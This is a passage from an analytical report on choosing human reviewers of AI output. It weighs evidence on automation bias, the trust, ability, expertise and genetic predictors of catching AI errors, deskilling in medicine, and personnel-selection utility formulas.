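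That estimate combines true and false answers, so it may reflect a general resistance to persuasion, which would also lead people to reject correct advice more often. The result fell just short of significance once Jones and colleagues corrected for testing ten subscales, though a related result on how much people's confidence changed remained significant.

People's prior knowledge of a question made more difference. The chatbot talked people out of a right answer in an estimated 82% of cases when they were 50% confident in it, and in 60% when they were 90% confident. Feedback also had a large effect. A consistently wrong chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time when they never learned the correct answers, and 21% of the time when they learned them after each conversation. That difference is about seven times as large as the difference associated with one standard deviation in need for cognition.

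Other measures of thinking style can predict worse judgement of AI output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think before they accept AI output in a writing task. Participants who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, judged the AI's output less accurately, with an odds ratio of 0.72. They may have been too willing to consider the AI's version, but that is a guess. An employer can't assume that every questionnaire about careful thinking will identify careful reviewers.

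Studies of who chooses to use AI are less relevant to selecting reviewers, who usually have no such choice because their job is to review the AI's output. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), optimism about AI predicted whether people used it for a task, but need for cognition did not.

### Why trust questionnaires are poor screening tests

Screening out people who say they trust machines too much may not work, because people who say they trust automation do not always use it more. Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, gave people questionnaires on personality, risk-taking, self-efficacy and desire for control, and studied their use of automation in a medical screening task. These traits predicted how much people said they trusted automation, but did not significantly predict how much they used it.

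*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites other studies in which a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI. It looks instead at how much people trust the system after each decision, on the idea that someone whose trust has just risen will be more likely to accept the next recommendation, right or wrong. However, *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* cites a study in which more trusting students followed AI recommendations more closely. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) concludes that it remains uncertain how far a disposition to trust carries over into behaviour.

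Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the questionnaires' content and timing. A general propensity to trust is very different from a judgment about a particular system. Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI straight after a task with AI, when people who had just relied on the chatbot had reason to report that they trusted it. That may explain some of the very large effect. Beck and colleagues also surveyed people about AI, but did so a week before the task, and the answers still predicted missed errors. An employer using a questionnaire would therefore do better with one about AI than with one about trust in general.

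Researchers have also studied the perfect automation schema, which combines high expectations (a belief that automated systems work flawlessly) with all-or-nothing thinking (a tendency to regard any system that errs as useless). Brady and colleagues found that high expectations correlated moderately with self-reported trust, while all-or-nothing thinking had almost no correlation with it. The same group of researchers carried out all of the underlying studies. These results concern attitudes and don't show whether people with high expectations miss more errors.

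A trust questionnaire gives an employer only part of the information needed to choose reviewers, even if it predicts behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item scale that predicts people's intention to rely on a system, but notes that neither a high nor a low score can establish good judgment. A good reviewer's trust should rise with evidence that the system works and fall with evidence that it doesn't, and a single questionnaire before the job starts can't measure those changes.

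### The DBH gene study

A gene looks like the clearest case of a predictor that separates skill at spotting wrong advice from general distrust of advice. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on the DBH gene, which affects the activity of an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine. Both chemicals carry signals between brain cells and play a part in working memory. The researchers expected people with low enzyme activity, and so relatively more dopamine, to cope better with an unreliable decision aid.

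They tested the DNA of 795 people at two points in the gene and selected 50 with the combination of variants linked to the lowest enzyme activity and 50 with the combination linked to the highest. The participants then played a simulated military command task. In each round, they had ten seconds to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to engage it. A decision aid recommended a pairing, and participants could click a button to see the distances they needed to check it. In the main part of the experiment, the aid was wrong in 40 of 200 rounds.

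| Correct decisions | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| When the aid was right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| When the aid was wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| All 200 rounds | 89.9% | 87.6% |

The groups also performed about equally well without the aid. The low-activity group checked the aid's recommendation more than twice as often as the high-activity group when it was wrong, but both groups checked about equally rarely when it was right. So the low-activity group caught more errors without making more wrong overrides. If we treat every mistaken decision as either a missed error or a wrong override, sensitivity (d′) was about 2.4 in the low-activity group and 2.0 in the high-activity group.

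An employer would see a much smaller difference among ordinary applicants, because the researchers compared only the two extremes. Group membership accounted for 12% of the variation in accuracy on wrong advice, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. This overstates the gene's importance, because the other 695 people, 87% of those tested, did not do the task. Most people differ less in this gene than the two groups did, but just as much in everything else that affects performance.

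To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the 100 participants were the only people at the extremes and everyone else was exactly halfway between them in enzyme activity and average performance. The correlation across all 795 would then be about 0.13. If half of the others were instead midway between the centre and one of the extremes, it would be about 0.18. Even between the extreme groups, if scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person with low enzyme activity would do better on wrong advice than one with high activity only about 70% of the time.

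Despite their article's confident title, the researchers wrote that others would need to replicate the result, preferably in larger samples, before anyone could draw firm conclusions about using genetic findings to select or train people. The article does not include a replication. It also notes that studies had linked COMT, another gene that affects dopamine, to working memory and related abilities, but that meta-analyses had found those links relatively weak and inconsistent.

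Parasuraman and colleagues think the DBH gene probably affects automation bias through working memory, but they had no memory scores for their participants to check this. If they are right, an employer would have no reason to test anyone's DNA, because a memory test would measure working memory more directly and also detect differences unrelated to this gene.

### Which mistakes each predictor forecasts

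The grades below show how strong the evidence is that each trait predicts missed errors and wrong overrides, so a trait can correlate strongly with general performance and still get a low grade.

| Predictor | Missed errors | Wrong overrides | Grade for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Fewer, on trick puzzles | Not established | Promising |
| Need for cognition | Fewer, by a little or a lot depending on the study | Not established, possibly more | Promising but inconsistent |
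| Sceptical attitude to AI | Fewer | More | Usable only where suspicion is wanted |
| Working memory and spatial ability | Not established | Not established | Untested for this purpose |
| Conscientiousness | Possibly fewer | Possibly more | Weak |
| Other personality traits | Inconsistent or not established | Not established | Very weak |
| General propensity to trust | Mostly no link with reliance | Mostly no link with reliance | Predicts attitudes |
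| DBH gene | Fewer, between extreme groups | No difference | Not ready for use |

Using any of the questionnaires to hire people would also change the answers. Participants in these studies had nothing to gain by claiming to enjoy hard thinking or to distrust AI, but applicants who guess what the employer wants to hear can answer accordingly. A good score on a reasoning or memory test is much harder to fake. But many employers already select people by qualifications or exams that depend partly on reasoning, so the remaining candidates may differ too little in that ability for another test to distinguish them.

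## Are domain experts or people experienced with AI safer reviewers?

Experienced specialists accept fewer wrong AI outputs than beginners in the same field, but they still accept many. Knowledge of AI protects reviewers less reliably, and people who know only a little about it may rely on it too much. Experts may also lose some of their skill once they work with AI every day.

### Task skill, seniority and knowledge of AI

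An employer who asks for an "experienced" reviewer could mean several kinds of people. In Nevada's unemployment appeals, one candidate might know benefit law well enough to decide any case without help. Another might have worked as a referee for 20 years, but almost entirely on one kind of dispute. A third might know how language models invent citations but have never read a benefit statute.

When an AI makes legal rulings, a reviewer who knows the law can work out the right ruling and compare it with the AI's. Someone who knows AI but not law will check that the citations exist, but can't tell whether they support the ruling. Seniority helps only to the extent that it has made the reviewer more skilled. Employers still select for it because, unlike skill, it appears on every CV.

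Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, also distinguish knowledge of a field from knowledge of AI, and add skill in data analysis as a third kind of expertise. They criticize most researchers for measuring expertise by asking people to rate themselves. Only 12 of the 41 papers they reviewed tested a system on the domain experts it was meant for. Much of the evidence about real specialists comes from medicine, where researchers usually record years of experience instead of testing skill.

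### Experienced doctors and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

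| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Approximate sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the group averages. It counts a correct rating after a wrong suggestion as a caught error, and a wrong rating after a correct suggestion as a wrong override. BI-RADS has several categories, so a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating. The true d′ is therefore somewhat higher.

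The inexperienced radiologists replaced correct suggestions with wrong answers about as often as they corrected wrong suggestions (20.3% against 19.8%). The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions and made the opposite mistake slightly less often, so they were better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

Nearly all of this advantage belonged to the most experienced group. If scores follow a normal distribution with the spread that Dratsch and colleagues report, a randomly chosen very experienced radiologist would do better on the wrong suggestions than an inexperienced one about 94% of the time. For a moderately experienced radiologist, the figure would be only about 61%, so an employer who required just "some experience" would have gained very little. The 94% figure is higher than that for any personality trait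 or attitude, though 27 people are too few to estimate it precisely.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions were simulated, their 30% error rate far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The drop from about 80% to 20% or 45% also overstates the damage from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised the 80% figure. Measuring the damage requires knowing how the same people perform without AI.

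In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers with different levels of experience looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced.

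Since beginners and veterans did equally well on these scans without AI, better reading skill can't easily explain why only the veterans weren't swayed by the AI. They may have seen more harmless features that resemble aneurysms, or had more confidence in their first impression. But the 30 readings per group probably came from three people, and three veterans who happened to be confident could produce this result.

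Both experiments suggest that experience protects well against false alarms. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, too, the beginners were most clearly worse than the others when the AI suggested too high a category. Experience may protect less well against errors of omission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten National Health Service breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Specialists who dismiss false alarms may still look less carefully where the AI has marked nothing.

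*Stuck on Suggestions*, the tumour-cell experiment with 28 pathology professionals, has a more ambiguous result on seniority. Participants averaged 0.51 on a version of the weight of advice, meaning they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. Each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, was associated with a score 0.06 lower, so the most senior band would score 0.18 lower than the most junior. The measure counts movement towards good advice as well as bad, so senior pathologists may just have been less willing to change their estimates. The comparison with beginners is also weak, because only two participants had less than five years' experience.

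Confidence was a poor guide to how much people relied on the AI in this experiment. People who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on it slightly less, but those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on it more. An expert's confidence in a judgment made while seeing the AI's answer may therefore come from the AI.

### Are experts safer on their own kind of work?

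Ziadeh and Knoche argue that much of the research exaggerates automation bias among professionals. They count nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't, though their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found it used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site on tasks that meant nothing to them, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant training, such as medical students, but gave them unfamiliar work. Seven studies gave experts a task that matched their real job, and of these, three found much weaker bias and four found none.

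This is a fair reason not to apply crowd workers' error rates to judges or doctors. It is weaker evidence that expertise protects people, because the crowd workers differed from the experts in many ways. They knew less, earned more by finishing quickly, and often had to predict future events that they couldn't verify from the file. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that a lack of incentive explains a large part of the bias. If so, a motivated beginner might do better than an expert who has to review 60 files in a morning.

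Experts can also do badly on familiar work. Wrong suggestions misled many of the radiologists reading mammograms and many of the Los Angeles caseworkers answering questions about food-assistance rules they used in their jobs. Experts' bias may well be weaker on average than crowd workers' but still too strong for a reviewer who is the last check on a decision. How strong the bias is depends heavily on how convincing the AI's errors are, which studies that count only "bias" or "no bias" leave out.

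### Why did West Point cadets follow less wrong advice?

The US Military Academy at West Point chooses its students carefully and trains them for years, so its cadets are a useful test of what selection and training can achieve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

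In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right and couldn't mislead anyone. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and trust in AI.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups were much more likely to leave correct advice unused, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They call this algorithm aversion. But the number of cadet trials counted this way, 516, is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524), which includes rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were right from the start would then count as averse even though they had nothing to change. The AI was right about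 half the time, so 44.4% of all trials is nearly nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so most of these "rejections" were probably agreement. The figures therefore don't measure how often either group rejected advice it needed.

The lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. West Point selects students for ability and character, then gives them military training, lessons on AI and a strong reason to care about identifying aircraft. The cadets were also mostly men (72%, against 43% of the public group) and all attended one American institution. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, for a tiny amount of course credit, so the volunteers may have been unusually keen. Average age hardly differed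 (22.8 against 22.1), but cadets may still have differed from civilian students in experience or maturity.

The groups also differed in skill at the task. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, where guessing would get 50%. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap, but five rounds are a very crude measure of skill.

Their regression gives little support to their explanation that education and exposure to AI helped the cadets. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model included membership of the West Point group, and neither did trust in AI, which was almost the same in both groups. Something about the cadets made a difference, but we can't tell what from this experiment. To separate the effects of selection and training, researchers would have to test cadets when they arrive and again when they graduate, and compare them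 with applicants whom West Point narrowly turned down.

If West Point cadets really are better reviewers, the reason matters a great deal to an agency that hopes to get the same result by giving its existing staff an AI course. It matters less to an employer who only wants to hire West Point graduates, who would benefit whether admission or training made the cadets better. But neither employer can count on the advantage if it came from the cadets' interest in a military task.

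Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was thoroughly trained and tested, whereas the public hardly responded to the description. Reviewers should pay attention to a system's track record, but the description in this experiment was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it couldn't improve anyone's accuracy.

### Can a little knowledge of AI make people worse reviewers?

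Horowitz and Kahn ran the original aircraft experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). The public group in the West Point comparison came from this experiment. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more experience were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

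A correlation describes such a curve badly because it assumes that each extra unit of experience has the same effect. An employer relying on a correlation might conclude that experience with AI is irrelevant, or set a low pass mark that turns away mildly distrustful beginners and admits the people most likely to defer. A short introductory course could even make staff more likely to defer. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't follow anyone through a course, so their curve shows differences between people, not how one person changes by learning more.

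It also isn't clear how much people at the top of the scale knew about AI, because a high score mostly reflected exposure to it. Familiarity, such as having heard or read about AI, made up two fifths of the score, and experience of using AI and of programming made up another two fifths. Knowledge, measured by two quiz questions, made up only a fifth, because just 25 of the 9,000 participants answered them correctly. The survey also dates from 2022, before chatbots became common in office work, and the same scale would place far more people at the upper end today.

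*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases.

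Doctors given the unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because the flawed recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points, if the errors didn't affect performance on the others. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

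The trial shows that a doctor with a medical degree and 20 hours of AI training can still follow a plausible wrong diagnosis, so an employer would be wrong to treat those two qualifications as proof of resistance. It doesn't show that the course was useless. Every participant had taken it, as Sánchez notes, so untrained doctors might have done even worse. Some of the difference between the groups also arose because good advice helped the other group.

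One reason may be that people's tendency to accept bad advice has little to do with whether it comes from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A course on how language models fail wouldn't necessarily help a reviewer who defers to any confident colleague.

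### How working with AI can wear away expertise

A reviewer can notice that an AI has missed something only if they are able to find it unaided. That ability needs practice, and the AI takes over some of the work that used to provide it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes how this could happen in diagnosis. Psychologists who see the AI's suggestion first may develop fewer explanations of their own, and may start to doubt their judgment whenever it differs from the AI's. Trainees may never acquire the skill. That last possibility is the most worrying for an agency that relies on reviewers trained before AI arrived, because the agency would eventually run out of them.

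The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works. Sánchez reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

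Any employer who selects reviewers for expertise should be alarmed if three months with AI really reduced experienced specialists' detection rate by a fifth. But the researchers did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so the patients may have differed. For example, if doctors tended to switch the AI on for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the unassisted procedures would have found fewer adenomas even if the doctors had lost no skill. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

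A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
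| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Their later rate of 36.3% mostly reflects who did the later procedures rather than a lasting gain. Three of the seven, all of whom had found polyps less often than the group average before AI, did 299 of the 678 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 of the 476 in the last. The gain disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the AI caused no lasting gain or loss in the doctors' skill.

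The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In trials, AI has helped most with small growths, so they could have missed a doctor who had stopped looking for them. There is even some evidence that trainees benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that people who had learned with AI had better results in later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

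Loss of skill is therefore plausible but not established, even in the specialty with the most direct evidence. Reviewers of written decisions could be at greater risk than these doctors, who still handled the instrument and searched the bowel themselves. A referee who now signs rulings instead of writing them gets much less practice at deciding cases. No study here has followed such people long enough to show whether they lose skill.

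### When should an employer require a qualification?

A qualification requirement makes most sense where an outsider can't recognise an error even when looking carefully. In the annotation experiment, participants caught most errors such as confused digits, but missed most errors that required knowing the rules for counting emissions. Any careful person could check for the first kind of error, but an employer has good reason to insist that reviewers checking for the second kind know the rules. Some laws require competent reviewers in any case.

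The requirement should concern the cases reviewers will see. Nevada would learn less about a referee from a general law degree than from a recent exam on unemployment benefits, and it would learn even more by directly testing whether candidates can find errors. Years of service are a reasonable substitute only where a pattern like the radiologists' holds, and their benefit came late. An employer can give everyone AI training after hiring, and has little evidence to justify rejecting an otherwise good candidate who lacks it.

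Strict requirements also have a drawback when the AI is usually right, because they exclude beginners, who often gain the most from it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, while the experienced ones did not. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* likewise concludes that AI support is especially promising for inexperienced clinicians, although participants' accuracy was only 40.0% when the AI was wrong, compared with 62.5% when it was right. At the mammography experiment's AI error rate of 30%, the very experienced radiologists would be 9.5 percentage points more accurate overall than the inexperienced ones. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time and everyone behaved as before, that lead would shrink to about 3 points. An employer might still pay for experienced reviewers to gain those 3 points in cancer screening, but perhaps not in invoice sorting.

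No qualification guarantees that an expert will disagree with the AI at the right moments. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4, now several generations old, scored a median of 76% on difficult cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors were fully qualified, but many of their disagreements with the model on cases like these would have been wrong. An expert who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful by catching the particular mistakes it makes, but medical exams don't test this ability.

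A certificate also doesn't show whether its holder will open the case file. The very experienced radiologists rated more than 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but they still got more than half wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A certificate can also go out of date. If a referee passes an exam in benefit law and then spends three years signing AI rulings, the agency needs to test that referee again before assuming the referee still knows the law.

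## How many more AI errors would selected reviewers catch?

Selected reviewers would probably catch only a few more of every hundred AI errors. If average reviewers catch 60% of an AI's errors, an employer who uses a test that weakly predicts how well people catch errors, and hires the top-scoring fifth of candidates, can expect reviewers who catch about 64%. An employer who has to hire nearly everyone who applies will gain almost nothing. A small gain can still be worth having, because most tests are cheap and some errors do great harm.

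### The selection-gain formula

Personnel psychologists have long used a simple formula to convert a test's validity into a gain in performance. *Continuous and monetary utility*, part of the guide to the statistics package personnelSelectionUtility, gives the formula, which assumes that test scores are normally distributed and that average performance rises in a straight line with them.

Since a candidate's expected performance is r times their test score, both in standard deviations from the average, the expected performance of a group of hires is r times their mean test score, i. Multiplying by SD, the standard deviation of performance between people, turns the answer into percentage points:

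average gain = r × i × SD

If the employer hires strictly from the top, i depends only on the share of candidates hired (the selection ratio). It equals the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by that share. For the top 20%, the cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations above average and the curve's height there is 0.28, so i is 0.28/0.20, or 1.40.

The table uses an illustrative mean of 60% and SD of 15 percentage points for the share of AI errors that each reviewer catches. With these figures, about two thirds of reviewers would catch between 45% and 75% of errors.

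| Candidates hired | i | Gain at r = 0.2 (points) | Gain at r = 0.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Top 80% | 0.35 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the invented Nevada example, referees caught 60 of the 100 wrong rulings in 1,000 appeals. Referees who scored in the top fifth would catch about 64 if selected with the weaker test and about 68 with the stronger one, so they would still miss about a third of the errors. If Nevada needs all its qualified referees to keep up with appeals, selecting with even a perfect test would not catch any more errors.

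Hiring more selectively also costs more because the employer has to find more candidates. Filling 20 posts from the top fifth takes 100 candidates. Filling them from the top tenth takes another 100 and adds about one point at r = 0.2. Cabrera and Raju (2001), in *Utility Analysis*, also cite evidence that the best applicants sometimes turn the job down. If half of all candidates would decline, regardless of their scores, the employer has to widen its selection from the top fifth to the top 40% to fill the same posts, and the gain falls from 4.2 points to 2.9.

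The gain depends as much on the SD as on the validity. Cabrera and Raju point out that strict routines leave less room for differences in ability or motivation to affect the work. If a compulsory checklist narrowed the SD among referees from 15 points to 5, the gain would fall from 4.2 points to 1.4.

### How often does the test choose the wrong person?

Taylor and Russell published another way of judging a test in 1939. They asked what share of the people hired would turn out to be good enough. personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the calculation, which needs the validity, the selection ratio and the base rate, meaning the share of all candidates who would be good enough. If X is the test score, Y is later performance, and both follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then:

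share of hires who are good enough = P(X and Y both above their cutoffs) / P(X above its cutoff)

If "good enough" means better than the median candidate, the base rate is 50%. With r = 0.2 and the top 20% hired, the share rises to about 61%. For 100 candidates, that gives:

| | Better than the median | Worse than the median |
|---|---|---|
| Hired (20) | 12 | 8 |
| Rejected (80) | 38 | 42 |

With only 20 posts, even a perfect test would reject 30 of the 50 better candidates. The weak test's mistake is giving eight of those posts to people from the worse half. A randomly chosen rejected candidate would be a better reviewer than a randomly chosen hired one about 40% of the time. At r = 0.4, about 73% of those hired would be better than the median candidate.

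The benefit of a selection test depends on the base rate, the share of candidates who are already good enough. If that share is 90%, hiring the top-scoring fifth on a test that correlates with performance at r = 0.2 raises it only to about 94% among those hired. If the share is 10%, the same test raises it to about 15%, so most of the people hired will still be inadequate.

These are averages over many hires, and a small office may do worse. An employer who hires five reviewers this way has about a 30% chance that most of them will be worse than the median candidate, compared with 50% without a test.

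### How do ordinary hiring methods compare?

Many of the selection methods employers use have a validity of 0.2 or lower. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined the evidence behind Schmidt and Hunter's standard 1998 estimates and lowered most of them. The last column below shows how many percentage points each method would add to the share of errors caught if the top 20% were hired and the SD were 15.

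| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Gain at revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 8.8 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 8.4 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 6.9 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 6.5 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.5 |

The gains are hypothetical because these validities mostly measure how well selection methods predict supervisors' ratings of overall job performance. A structured interview that identifies cooperative, productive employees may not help find people who notice a false citation.

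The evidence on need for cognition suggests a similar gain. Jones and colleagues found 3.9 percentage points less persuasion per standard deviation of need for cognition. This figure already equals r × SD, so multiplying it by 1.40 gives 5.5 points for the top fifth, though some of that could be resistance to good advice.

### The dispute over range restriction

Much of the fall in the estimates comes from a disagreement about range restriction, which arises when the people in a study differ less on the test than job candidates do. If an agency hires only the top half of candidates on a reasoning test, then checks whether the scores predict who catches errors, it has no low scorers to compare. If the validity among all candidates is 0.3, the agency will find a correlation of only about 0.19 among its staff.

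Researchers can correct for this if they know how much the spread of scores has shrunk, but few studies report it. Meta-analysts therefore applied the shrinkage from those few studies to all the others. Sackett and colleagues object that the studies that reported shrinkage had tested applicants, whereas about 80% of studies tested people already in the job, whom employers had usually chosen by some other method.

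Hiring the top half of applicants by test score cuts the standard deviation of those scores from 1 to 0.60, which justifies raising the observed correlation by about two thirds. Hiring on another measure that correlates 0.5 or less with the test usually leaves the standard deviation at 0.90 or more. For cognitive ability, the average observed correlation behind the 1998 figure was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues left out the range restriction correction, added more studies and arrived at 0.31. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, with an estimate of 0.23.

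Other psychologists think this goes too far. Oh, Le and Roth described conditions under which range restriction matters even among current employees. Sackett and colleagues accept that it can, for example when an employer has hired the top tenth or fewer of applicants using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the new test, but they consider such cases rare. In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), they maintain that omitting the correction usually causes only a modest underestimate. In *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) identified another source of inflated estimates, the use of national norms instead of the spread among recent local applicants. The dispute has continued, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) supported the continued use of ability tests in *In defence of cognitive ability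 testing*.

For choosing reviewers, what the tests are meant to predict matters more. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports that mental ability had an average validity of 0.49 against hands-on performance tests but only 0.27 against supervisors' ratings. Catching planted errors resembles a hands-on test, so ability might predict it better than the revised estimate suggests. But Sackett and colleagues point out that hands-on tests measure what people can do for a short time when they know they are being watched. Effort matters more when a reviewer has to check the last file on a Friday afternoon.

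Supervisors also add a lot of noise to their ratings. According to *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do*, Foster and colleagues argued in 2024 that even the most optimistic estimates understate how well common tests predict the part of the ratings that reflects the employee. An employer can avoid much of that noise by counting the errors each reviewer catches.

None of this justifies raising the correlations from experiments on automation bias by a standard amount. Most of those experiments used volunteers whom no employer had selected, and applicants may be more alike. If the standard deviation of applicants' reasoning scores is only 70% as large as the volunteers', the same relationship between reasoning and performance produces a 30% smaller gain.

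### Why the real gain may be smaller or larger

Brady and colleagues note that most of what is known about how personal traits relate to performance with automation comes from small experiments whose findings vary. In a sample of only 48 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a gain of 0.4 to 11.3 percentage points for an employer who hires the top fifth.

Published results also tend to overstate correlations, because statistically significant findings are more likely to be published. If a trait's true correlation with performance is 0.2, only about 27% of experiments with 48 people will find a significant positive result. The correlations reported in those experiments will average about 0.37, so an employer who reads only the significant findings will expect nearly twice the real gain. Testing many traits makes the problem worse. If a researcher tests ten traits that are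 unrelated to each other and none predicts performance, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant.

Even a well-studied method works better in some workplaces than in others. Structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, but across the middle 80% of settings it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer compare methods by the low end of each method's range as well as its average.

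An employer can overestimate the gain by correcting only some of its figures for measurement error. Suppose reviewers' catch rates, each based on 20 planted errors, have an SD of 15 points. Chance alone would produce an SD of about 11 points, so the real differences between reviewers have an SD of only about 10. Noise in the catch rates lowers the observed correlation and raises the observed SD by the same factor, so their product is still right. An employer who corrects the correlation upwards but keeps the SD of 15 will overstate the gain by more than 40%.

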